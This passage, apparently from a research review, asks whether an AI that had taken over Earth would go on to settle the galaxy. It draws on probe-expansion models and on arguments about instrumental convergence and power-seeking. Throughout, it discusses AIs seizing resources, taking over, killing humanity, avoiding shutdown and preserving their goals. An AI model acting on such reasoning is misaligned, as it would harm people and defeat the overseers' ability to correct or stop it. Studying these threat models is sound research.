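A more serious problem is how the probes get their material. Nicholson and Forgan assume that each probe collects gas on the way and has a perfect copy ready when it arrives. Interstellar gas typically contains about one atom per cubic centimetre, so over three light years a one-square-metre scoop would gather about 50 milligrams, nearly all of it hydrogen and helium. A probe could stop and mine an asteroid instead, but it would lose the speed it had gained. The figure of 10 million years therefore applies to probes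 that fly past the stars without settling, and even these need a way to build copies from so little gas.

All of these fleets copy themselves because their builders lacked the resources to launch a probe to every star. An AI with a finished Dyson swarm would have enough. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, sending one 15-tonne fusion probe to each of the galaxy's hundred billion stars would take about 16 days of the sun's output. At 80% of light speed, the probes would reach the far edge in less than 100,000 years. They might have to fly more slowly because dust is much thicker inside a galaxy than between galaxies. But even at 10% of light speed, direct flights would take only 750,000 years, a sixth of the time the probes would need if they stopped every ten light years for 500 years of copying. Each probe would still have to build an industry when it arrived, but no other probe would have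 to wait for it.

### Why some stars might be missed

The models so far assume that every colony able to send probes onward does so. Landis drops this assumption in *The Fermi Paradox*, a 1993 conference paper. In his model, ships have a limited range, so each colony can reach only a small number of suitable stars, N. The colonies are too far apart to control one another, and each develops its own culture. A new colony founds others with probability P. Otherwise it never expands, and nobody else can take its star.

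This makes expansion a *percolation* problem, like water seeping through porous rock. If each colony could reach five new stars that no other colony could reach, the expansion could continue indefinitely only if, on average, more than one of the five went on to found others, so P would have to be above one fifth. In practice, colonies compete for the same stars, which raises the threshold. On a cubic grid where every star has six neighbours, it is 0.311. Below this critical probability, the expansion always ends after a finite number of colonies, with an outer shell of colonies that do not expand. Above it, the expansion can fill most of the grid but leaves small voids enclosed by such colonies. At the threshold, both the settled and the empty regions can be arbitrarily large.

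Landis counts five suitable stars within 30 light years of the sun, meaning single stars fairly similar to it. He guesses that P is one third but admits nobody can estimate it reliably. These two values happen to put the galaxy very close to the threshold.

Wiley objects that no colony would keep the same attitude forever. He reruns the model with colonies that occasionally change their minds, and finds that any nonzero chance of this eventually lets the expansion reach every star. Letting colonies die can have the same effect, because a death in the outer shell opens a path for the colonies trapped behind it. But if colonies die too soon, the whole civilisation dies out before it fills the grid.

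Landis also holds the stars still, whereas Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues let them drift past one another, as real stars do. They also assume that only some stars are worth settling. If the stars stood still, a probe's range would have to reach about the fourth-nearest suitable star, on average, for the settlers to get almost everywhere. With a range of 10 light years and the density of stars near the sun, at least 38% of stars would have to be suitable. When the stars move, this minimum no longer applies, because a colony without a target in range can wait until one drifts closer. The fastest stars carry their colonies at about 100 kilometres per second, which is enough to cross the galaxy in 300 million years, even if the probes are slow and suitable stars are rare. Tipler reached the same figure from assumptions about rockets.

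Even after the edge has crossed the galaxy, some stars may be empty, because settlements die out. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues count a settlement as dead when it can no longer launch probes or has permanently lost interest in doing so. If T_l is the average time between launches to suitable stars and T_s is the average lifetime of a settlement, the settled fraction of these stars levels off at

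X = 1 − T_l / T_s

If settlements last twice as long as the interval between launches, half of the suitable stars are settled at any time (X = ½). If T_s is shorter than T_l, settlements die out before they can replace themselves. Suppose 3% of stars are suitable, probes can travel 10 light years and settlements last a million years. Each settlement then waits about 350,000 years between opportunities to launch, and roughly a third of the suitable stars are empty at any time.

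The simulations mostly agree with the equation, but their stars are not evenly spread. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years on average and had to wait about 210,000 years between launches, so they should all have disappeared. But some survived in small clusters, where neighbours were close enough to resettle each other's empty systems repeatedly.

### How complete would one AI's expansion be?

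Most of the unsettled gaps in these models come from assumptions that suit living settlers better than machines. Landis finds five suitable stars within 30 light years because he counts only stars like the sun. At the density Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use, there are about 260 stars of all kinds within that distance. Probes could use many of the red dwarfs and double stars that Landis excludes. If probes had a range of 30 light years and could use just 1.4% of stars as stepping stones, the stars would be almost fully connected even if they didn't move.

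Barlow makes a similar objection to Landis's percolation model, in which nobody ever tries a star a second time. In Barlow's model, colonies can reach thousands of stars and stay in contact with their neighbours. If several probes fail and leave a region unexplored, the colonies around it notice and send more.

P also means something different for an AI. Landis chose one third because he thought a civilisation might destroy itself, survive but never leave home, or go on to settle other stars. Copies of one AI with one goal would not divide like this. If the goal calls for expansion, each working copy expands, and P is close to the chance that the machinery works. If that chance is 90% and each star has five neighbours that could reach it, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000, and later probes can try again. A few copies that refused to continue would make little difference, because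 the others could go round them. On the cubic grid, more than two thirds of the colonies would have to refuse before the expansion was certain to stop. Copying errors, which Sagan and Newman feared, might produce copies that refuse, but they would have to produce an enormous number of them.

Factory failures would also leave few gaps, as long as neighbours can replace the lost factories. If a factory lasts a million years and can launch a new probe every 500 years, the equation gives a settled fraction of 99.95%. Barlow points out that machines may also outlive the civilisation that built them.

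The models are much less informative about failures that happen everywhere at once, because they treat each colony's fate as mostly independent of the others. That is reasonable when every colony has its own culture, but copies of one AI share their design and goal, so a fault in one may be a fault in all. If one copy's reasoning leads it to stop, the same reasoning may lead the rest to stop. P could then fall from nearly one to nearly zero, skipping the intermediate values that produce the patchwork of settled and empty regions in Landis's model.

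Barlow's design includes a way to stop all the probes. Every 100 years, the first colonies ask Earth "Shall we continue?" If they get no positive answer for 1,000 years, they pass on an order to build no more probes. The order travels at the speed of light, over a hundred times faster than the expansion. If the edge of the expansion is 50,000 light years away when the order goes out, the probes will advance less than 500 light years before it reaches them.

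## Why would an AI with almost any goal want more matter and energy?

An AI that could fill the galaxy with probes would still need a reason to do so. The usual argument is that matter and energy help with almost any goal, so we can expect an AI to want them even if we know nothing else about its goals.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He used the word *drives* for tendencies that he expected advanced AI systems to share unless someone explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work).

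Omohundro's main example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to acquire computing power, which would help it choose better moves, and money, which would buy it chess books and tutors. It would rather have them early, because it can then use them for longer and nobody else can take them first. Since most resources are in space, Omohundro concludes that such systems would explore space and try to be the first to reach each region. Wanting to win more chess games would be enough to give the robot a reason to do this.

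Omohundro expects the robot to also get more out of what it already has, since a better search algorithm takes resources to develop only once and helps for the rest of the robot's existence. But with a goal like this, a more efficient robot still has reason to acquire more. If a better algorithm doubles the number of games the robot can win with a joule of energy, it also doubles what the robot gains from each additional joule.

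### Cheap probes and a large return

The usual definition comes from Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*, which calls an instrumental goal *convergent* if achieving it would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. Philosophers dispute how much of this inference is right. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, while *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) rejects the arguments that agents would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe.

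Bostrom argues that even an AI without rivals could easily use more than one planet's matter and energy, because advanced technology could turn them into almost anything, including faster computers, additional minds, backup systems and defences. People often pile up wealth to gain status, friends and influence, and an AI with no society to impress would lack those reasons. Bostrom rejects the conclusion that such an AI might therefore need only enough computers to run its own mind.

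Getting the material would also become easier. Once an AI can build a self-copying probe, a single success opens up a large part of the universe, provided nobody else lives there. Bostrom therefore thinks that expansion could be worthwhile even if the AI had little use for what it gained. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a star like the sun gives off enough energy in about five microseconds to launch one of their fusion probes, so the AI would not have to gain much. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, estimates that the reachable matter and energy could support 10^85 or more computing operations, equivalent to 10^58 simulated human lives.

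An impatient AI might care less about distant gains. If it discounts the future exponentially, a unit of resources t years from now is worth e^(−rt) units today. This factor shrinks much faster than the settled region grows, so gains in the far future are worth almost nothing today. Bostrom replies that the resources a later launch uses are discounted by the same factor as its gains, so if a launch is worthwhile now, a similar launch in 100 million years will be worthwhile then.

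That constant matters because an AI must use resources on a launch before it gets anything back. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a gain that arrives after 600 years counts for about one four-hundredth of its size. Even at that discount, a star provides far more than the launch used. But the Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so a gain there would count for less than one part in 10^10,000. An AI with this discount rate could spread through the Milky Way one star at a time and never find it worthwhile to leave the galaxy.

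Bostrom names other limits. If probes take a lot of resources to build, an AI may have better uses for those resources at home, and an AI that starts late may find that others have already taken everything. He also concedes that an AI unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic problems that nobody fully understands.

### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. Their universe consists of n separate regions, each in some state s. At every step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Its resources determine which actions are available, and the actions use up resources or produce new ones. Space travel fits into this scheme: the agent can't affect a distant region until it has acquired and spent whatever the trip requires. When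 the agent stops, it scores the final state of the universe by adding up the scores of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows the plan with the highest total score. It is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gets the same score.

Suppose the agent could take resources from such a region and recover whatever it used to get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch" and give the example of a solar panel, which takes energy to make but later generates at least that much. If the agent doesn't need the invested resources elsewhere, at least one optimal plan includes the cheap lunch. This is a weak result, since a plan that leaves the region alone might score equally well. But if the extra resources would allow a better outcome somewhere else, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

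The result also covers an agent that cares about the region to some extent. Let u be the best total that the agent can achieve in the other regions without this region's resources, and V the total it can achieve there with them. Let Δ be the difference between the region's highest and lowest possible scores. Every optimal plan takes resources from the region if

V > u + Δ

The AI scores at most u plus the region's highest score if it leaves the region alone, and at least V plus the region's lowest score if it uses the region. The second total is larger whenever the inequality holds.

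For example, an AI might have 20 units of energy and a workshop in region A that makes one paperclip per unit. Region B is a forest. Clearing it uses 10 units and yields 50, which would leave the AI with 60 units for making paperclips. The AI scores one point per paperclip, but if it clears the forest, it loses all the value it places on the forest.

| Value of the forest to the AI | Score if it leaves the forest | Score if it clears the forest | Choice |
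|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | Clears it |
| 30 | 50 | 60 | Clears it |
| 50 | 70 | 60 | Leaves it |

The forest survives if the AI values it at more than 40 paperclips, the net gain from clearing it. The forest also survives if the AI places no value on it but would have to use 10 units to get only 8 from it.

An agent will leave a region alone only if it values the region roughly in its present state, so an AI may change even a forest it values. Suppose the AI values the forest at 50 points for its trees, and can spend each unit of energy on either a paperclip or new trees worth two points. It then spends all 20 units on trees and scores 90. If it cares about nothing else in the forest, it will plant over the streams and clearings. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find the same thing in a toy universe made of bits, where the agent wants as many ones as possible. It can burn a bit to gain energy,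 or spend energy to turn a zero into a one. It burns almost every bit in a region it doesn't value, as long as there are enough zeros to change elsewhere, and it burns or changes almost every zero in a region it does value.

The theorems prove less than the toy universe suggests. They show that an optimal plan takes some resources from the region, but it takes all of them only if each further portion yields at least as much as collecting it uses up. If collecting the last five units in the forest would use up six, an optimal plan leaves them there.

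The model also assumes that the agent maximises a fixed score, predicts the results of its actions perfectly and finds the best of all possible plans. The agent scores only the final state, so it has no preference for getting results sooner. The regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and other agents appear only as predictable parts of a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could maximise perfectly, but they expect that a powerful enough approximation would also strip a region of its resources if it could work out how.

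*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies the part of the argument that doesn't depend on the AI's goal. Adding options can't lower the best result an agent can achieve, as long as its old options remain available and just as easy to use. In practice, however, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke others to respond. A takeover removes most of this danger on Earth, but not the danger from rivals elsewhere.

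### Material, computing and security

Omohundro and Bostrom give several reasons for wanting resources, and these reasons apply to different goals.

An AI may want material because its goal is to make something. A paperclip maximiser can turn any iron it reaches into paperclips, and an AI that wants as many happy minds as possible can build computers to run them. If distant paperclips count as much as nearby ones, the billionth galaxy is as useful as the first. This is the simplest reason for unlimited expansion, but it applies only to goals that depend on quantity. An AI that wants to keep one garden in perfect order needs only a limited amount of soil and water for it.

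The gardener may still want more computing to plan with. In Bostrom's example, an AI cares only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet, but collects resources from the rest of the universe to calculate better ways of using that volume. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an older example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might turn the Earth into supercomputers. A proof would take up almost no room, but the machine doesn't know how much computing it will need to find one.

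More computing eventually requires more matter. *On eating the sun* describes a limit, derived by the physicist Seth Lloyd, on how many calculations a computer can do per second. The limit is proportional to the computer's energy, nearly all of which is in the form of mass. A similar limit applies to memory. These limits give an AI a strong reason to take the sun, which has about 330,000 times the mass of the Earth and accounts for most of the mass within four light years.

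Distant stars are less useful for planning. An answer from a computer on the far side of the galaxy would take up to 75,000 years to reach the gardener, and one from another galaxy would take millions. Bostrom also notes that information has no instrumental value if it would never change a decision. So the need for computing can give an AI a reason to expand well beyond the Earth, but not much reason to reach the furthest galaxies.

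*Security* matters to any AI whose goal could still fail. Omohundro points out that damage usually happens in one place, so an AI can protect itself by keeping copies in several. It doesn't need many. If ten sites each have a 1% chance of destruction in a given period, and their fates are independent, the chance of losing them all is one in 10^20. Protection from natural disasters therefore gives an AI a reason to build some outposts, but little reason to settle every star.

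Rivals are different, because the defence an AI needs against them depends on how many resources they have. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an AI that might meet aliens after expanding for hundreds of millions of years. An AI that waited to see aliens before expanding could be at a severe disadvantage. Suppose an alien civilisation starts expanding from 100 million light years away at 90% of light speed. Light from the start of the expansion takes 100 million years to reach the AI and the probes take 111 million, so the AI has 11 million years' warning. That may be long enough to fill one galaxy, but by then the aliens could have taken thousands. An AI that took this possibility seriously would have a reason to expand early, even if everything it cared about was on one planet.

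| Goal | Material | Computing | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, anywhere | Without limit | As long as better plans mean more paperclips | As long as it can make or lose paperclips |
| One planet in perfect order for as long as possible | For upkeep | As long as answers arrive in time to help | As long as the planet lasts |
| A proof of one theorem | Very little | Until it finds the proof | Until it finds the proof |
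| Ten thousand paperclips by Friday | Very little | Very little | Until Friday |

The table is based on a literal reading of each goal. Even an AI with one of the last two goals might have some use for more resources, to keep checking whether it had really finished.

### Why not take space and leave the Earth alone?

Yudkowsky and Soares give a recent version of the argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They expect a superintelligence to care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things" rather than a single goal like paperclips, and they expect some of these things to be open-ended, meaning that no fixed amount would be enough. Such an AI would want all the stars as resources and would want to share them with as few other superintelligences as possible. A group of AIs that had agreed to divide the universe would have the same reason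 to keep newcomers out. A superintelligence would also prefer fast plans, because they leave less time for something to go wrong.

This gives the AI a reason to interfere with people, who might build another superintelligence. But it could prevent that by taking away their ability to build one, without taking the planet apart. If the takeover has already killed everyone, the danger is gone. The argument that the AI would use up the Earth therefore has to rest on its wanting the planet's matter and energy.

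The Earth's resources are a tiny part of what the solar system offers, so some people expect an AI to leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Seen from the sun, the Earth covers only about 4.5×10^−10 of the sky. An AI that surrounded the sun with collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that fraction of the sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it, but he won't give it away unless he wants to.

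He also rejects the idea that humans could keep their sunlight by trading with the AI. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this doesn't show that trading with someone is more profitable than taking their land. When cars made horses' work worth less than their hay, owners sent horses to glue factories.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion from their model. Even with more energy available elsewhere, an AI would have reason to spare the Earth only if taking its resources used up more than it gained. They think such a loss is unlikely, since a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. In the earlier example, suppose the AI also gets a million units of energy from space. Clearing the forest still lets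 it make 40 more paperclips, 1,000,060 instead of 1,000,020.

Abundant energy from space can lead an AI to spare the forest if it cares slightly about the forest and each additional paperclip matters less to it than the one before. Suppose its score for paperclips is the natural logarithm of their number. Clearing the forest raises the score by 1.1 without the energy from space, but by only 0.00004 with it. An AI that valued the forest at 0.001 would therefore spare it only if it had the energy from space. An AI that valued the forest at zero would clear it either way.

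Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would need few resources to spare people. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone, which is about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But he and Soares argue in *Resources for Chapter 5*, another supplement to the book, that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

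## Would most AIs act on that reason?

An agent can have a use for something without ever trying to get it. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI might likewise have a use for other stars but never send probes to them.

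### From useful to worth pursuing

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

1. *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
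3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The second claim is harder to prove than the first because it concerns agents, and an agent usually has several goals. Thorstad is sure that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim is harder still because it also concerns how much power agents would pursue. Most people want a salary, but far fewer would rob a bank, and very few want to rule the world.

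Expansion involves similar steps. Matter from space could be useful to an AI, the AI might fetch some of it, and it might keep going until it had everything within reach. An AI that settled a dozen stars as a precaution and then stopped would take the second step but not the third.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the first claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the probability of success is enough, then a spare factory on Mars promotes the goal of making ten thousand paperclips, since something might go wrong with the factories on Earth. But the increase may be so small that the AI has stronger reasons to do something else.

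People who defend the third claim often argue that an AI's goals would differ from ours. Thorstad replies that a small difference, such as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea, wouldn't make an AI dangerous. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about humanity's loss of control, or care so much about something else that the loss hardly counted. Thorstad doubts that training would go so badly wrong, since language models already understand a good deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about how a more powerful system would behave.

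If an AI has already killed everyone, its concern for people was clearly too weak. But the green tea example still applies to the rest of the universe, because an AI could be disastrously wrong about people and still have no strong views about other galaxies.

### Counting reward functions

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals lead to power-seeking. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and the agent follows the plan that gets it the most reward. Turner and colleagues keep the layout of the states fixed and work out how the best plan changes when the rewards change.

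For example, suppose an agent can either shut down forever, in a state called Off, or stay on and settle in one of two other states, X and Y. Its goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, so only the state it ends in matters. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 3, 1 and 0 among the three states.

| Off | X | Y | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Shut down |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Shut down |
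| 1 | 3 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Stay on |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. Swapping the rewards of Off and X turns the two rows where shutting down is best into two where staying on is best, and staying on is also best in the remaining two. Turner and colleagues use the same kind of swap to prove that if one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers, at least as many arrangements of any given rewards make the larger branch best as the smaller one. If staying on led to 999 possible final states and the rewards were all different, shutting down would be best in only one arrangement in a thousand.

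They define the *power* of a state as, roughly, the best result an agent can achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent with one possible final state gets 1/2 on average, and an agent that can choose between two gets 2/3. An agent with a thousand options gets 0.999, and a thousand more add only 0.0005. In this model, an agent that already has many options will probably find a better one if it gets more, but the improvement is usually tiny. An AI in control of the Earth already has very many options.

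The theorem also applies to Pac-Man, where running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others. Most of the rewards we could use in place of the game's usual score favour staying alive. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from agents that always find the best plan to many other ways of making decisions.

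Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They also give an example in which most agents should choose the option that gives them less power. A long route leads to three final states, and a shorter route leads to two of them. The long route gives more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but an agent should take it only if the best state is the one the shorter route doesn't reach, which is true for one in three agents. An AI that could get what it wanted on Earth would similarly have little reason to go through other galaxies.

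Thorstad has three objections to using the theorem as evidence of danger. First, the theorem concerns shutdown. Second, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Third, power in their sense is harmless in itself, since even an agent that wants to save the whales needs it. After a takeover, there may be nobody left who could shut the AI down, so the unproved conjecture about resources matters most.

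Next, Thorstad imagines replacing the Off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go, we could protect ourselves by building a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because all the ways of counting sheep are much the same to them, we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states.

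Any counting argument for expansion has a similar problem. There are far more ways to arrange a galaxy than a planet, so if we assign rewards to arrangements at random, the highest reward will almost always go to one that requires the galaxy. But an AI that cares only about the Earth would be indifferent between arrangements that differ only elsewhere in the galaxy.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards doesn't tell us how the agent itself will behave. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but he didn't get his actual values by chance. If we added blackmail and murder to the options, most arrangements of the values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Training also shapes an AI's values, though less reliably than its developers would like.

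### What random desires favour

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, an idea he takes from Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His superintelligent agent, Sia, gives every possible world a number for how well it satisfies her desires. Each number has the same expected value, is equally likely to fall above or below it, and is independent of the others. Sia chooses the act with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average of the numbers for the worlds it might lead to, weighted by how likely each world is.

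In a single, final choice between two acts, such as launching probes or staying at home, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three options, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each, and with four, at least 12.5%.

Gallow finds three biases in more complicated cases, one of which is that Sia favours acts that leave less to chance if her desires follow a normal distribution. The value of an act that might lead to many different worlds is an average of many random numbers, so it usually falls near the middle. An act with one certain result is more likely to score very high or very low, and therefore more likely to be the best. In one of his examples with three acts, the probabilities of each being the best are 38%, 33% and 29%.

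Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that new desires would make her choose prize *a*, while her present ones let her choose whichever of *a* and *b* she likes better. She might also care about whether her desires change, so she has three outcomes to compare: *a* with new desires, *a* with her present desires, and *b* with her present desires. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the three, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

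The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for one of four others on later days. If its preferences among the five are random, today's prize has only a one in five chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait.

These biases don't amount to a desire for resources or even for survival. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to choose either.

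His assumption that each world's number is independent of the others is hard to accept. An AI with almost any goal we could describe should value two worlds about equally if they differ by one paperclip. If its desires were independent, they would be an enormous list of unrelated likes and dislikes. The even odds between launching and staying depend partly on this assumption, so they are a poor estimate of what a real AI would do.

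### When power is the better choice

Tarsney also draws an agent's goals at random, but he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. His agent moves through a *decision tree*. At some points it chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random. Every path ends in one of a fixed number of outcomes. A complete plan for the tree produces a *lottery*, which gives each outcome a probability. Each branch therefore has a set of lotteries available, and the agent takes the branch with the lottery it values most.

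Tarsney assumes that the agent's goals are random, that no outcome is more likely than another to be valuable, that no set of values is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He calls a type of advantage *weakly* convergent if such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the option that has it as the one that doesn't, *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the option that has it, and *absolutely* convergent if the probability of choosing that option is 1. He then tries four definitions of power.

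| Option A gives more power than option B if | Choice of a random agent |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and more | More likely A |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and every slight variation on them | A, with probability 1 |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and more, after we swap some outcomes | At least as likely A |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and every slight variation on them, after we swap some outcomes | More likely A |

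Survival fits the first definition if an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. Energy and computing power fit the second if they make the agent better at everything it might try to do. In that case, the agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get them. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

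His main negative result is that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will choose. To see why, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The *shield* lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The *spotlight* lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. With the shield it can rule out the bad outcome and be sure of getting 1, while with the spotlight it gets only 11/12 on average. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It gets 1/4 on average with the spotlight and only 1/9 with the shield. Whether the shield or the spotlight gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

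An AI deciding whether to expand could face a similar choice. Staying compact might protect it better against a few disasters, including one caused by its own distant copies, but spreading out might improve its chances of getting something rare and valuable. An AI might therefore be more likely to expand if it is hard to satisfy.

*Absolute power* avoids this problem. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can always get its favourite, so no position could be better for it, and almost absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of such power than about agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and can mean losing a quiet private life. He makes an exception for agents that already expect very good results without more power, or that would have to give up a lot to get it.

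### What changes after a takeover

An AI that has taken over the Earth seems close to Tarsney's case of absolute power, but how much more power it could gain depends on which outcomes it cares about. If it cares only about the Earth, it can already bring about almost anything it wants there, and controlling distant galaxies would add little to its power. But an AI that cares what happens in the Andromeda galaxy has no power over that yet and can gain some only by expanding.

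Tarsney's exception may also apply. Suppose an AI rates its future on a scale from 0 to 1 and expects 0.9999 if it stays at home. Expansion could add at most 0.0001, so the AI should refuse to launch if it thinks the chance that launching would ruin everything is above 1 in 10,000. An AI that expected only 0.5 at home might accept a risk of almost one half.

Gallow's biases could point in opposite directions on expansion. If each newly settled star gives an AI more to decide, the bias towards having more choices later favours expansion. But machines that are millions of light years away and out of contact may leave more to chance than machines at home, and the bias against leaving things to chance would then count against sending them. Tarsney's model doesn't include this difficulty, because his agent is certain that it will keep pursuing the same goals.

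Other values might also hold an AI back. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to countries, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors, because they also care a little about people in other states. Concern for people did not stop the AI from taking over, but it could still have other values that conflict with expansion, such as wanting all its copies to stay in close contact.

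To stay at home, an AI would probably need values that made it object to expansion itself. Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank is that he objects to robbery, and he would still object if it took no effort. An AI in control of the sun's output could launch probes with very little effort, so having better things to do might not keep it at home. If having more galaxies would serve just one of its values and taking them would violate none, it could send the probes and carry on with everything else.

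An AI might also dislike power for its own sake. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think this as likely as liking power for its own sake. A takeover makes dislike less likely, because an AI that disliked power would be less likely to seize it. A takeover might also be evidence about the AI's other goals. Suppose half of all AIs have goals that more galaxies would help them achieve, and these AIs are three times as likely as the others to take over. Then three quarters of the AIs that take over would have such goals. But if AIs take over mainly to avoid being switched off, both kinds might be equally likely to do it, and a takeover would then be no evidence about whether they would expand.

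The orthogonality thesis can also count against Bostrom's expectation of expansion. If a superintelligence can have almost any goal, it could value unspoiled nature, want to stay within the solar system or prefer to use few resources. Developers might plausibly build in such limits. But they presumably didn't want a takeover either, so we can't assume that the limits they chose would survive whatever went wrong. Some limits might also fail to prevent expansion. An AI that hated waste might have a reason to travel to other stars, because they use up their fuel whether or not anyone collects the energy.

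Rivals might stop an AI from Earth from taking most of what it could reach, but it would still have a reason to take the rest. The universe is so old and large that such an AI may seem very unlikely to be the first to spread. Expecting rivals, though, assumes that other civilisations or their machines expand, and whatever leads them to do so might lead an AI from Earth to do the same.

Gallow thinks careful empirical work on the desires AI systems are likely to have would tell us more than reasoning about randomly chosen ones. To predict what an AI would do after a takeover, we would also need to know which of those desires extend beyond the Earth, and whether any of them can ever be satisfied.

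## Would its goals call for expansion?

Gallow, Tarsney, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares all model agents that rank outcomes consistently and work towards the best one they can reach. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". A real superintelligence might have conflicting preferences, or habits that don't amount to a goal, in which case the theorems might not apply to it.

### Must a superintelligence have a consistent goal?

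The usual argument that a superintelligent AI must have consistent preferences is that inconsistent ones would make it waste resources. Suppose an AI prefers copper to nickel, iron to copper, and nickel to iron, and will give up one unit of energy for each swap it likes. If it starts with iron, it will trade for nickel, then copper, then iron again. It then has what it started with, minus three units of energy, and is willing to repeat the cycle. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. After a takeover there may be nobody left to offer the trades, but the AI could waste energy in the same way by endlessly rebuilding one kind of mine as another.

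Shah describes the *coherence argument* in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. According to this argument, an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a *dominated strategy*, meaning some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't keep wasting things it values, so it would maximise expected utility.

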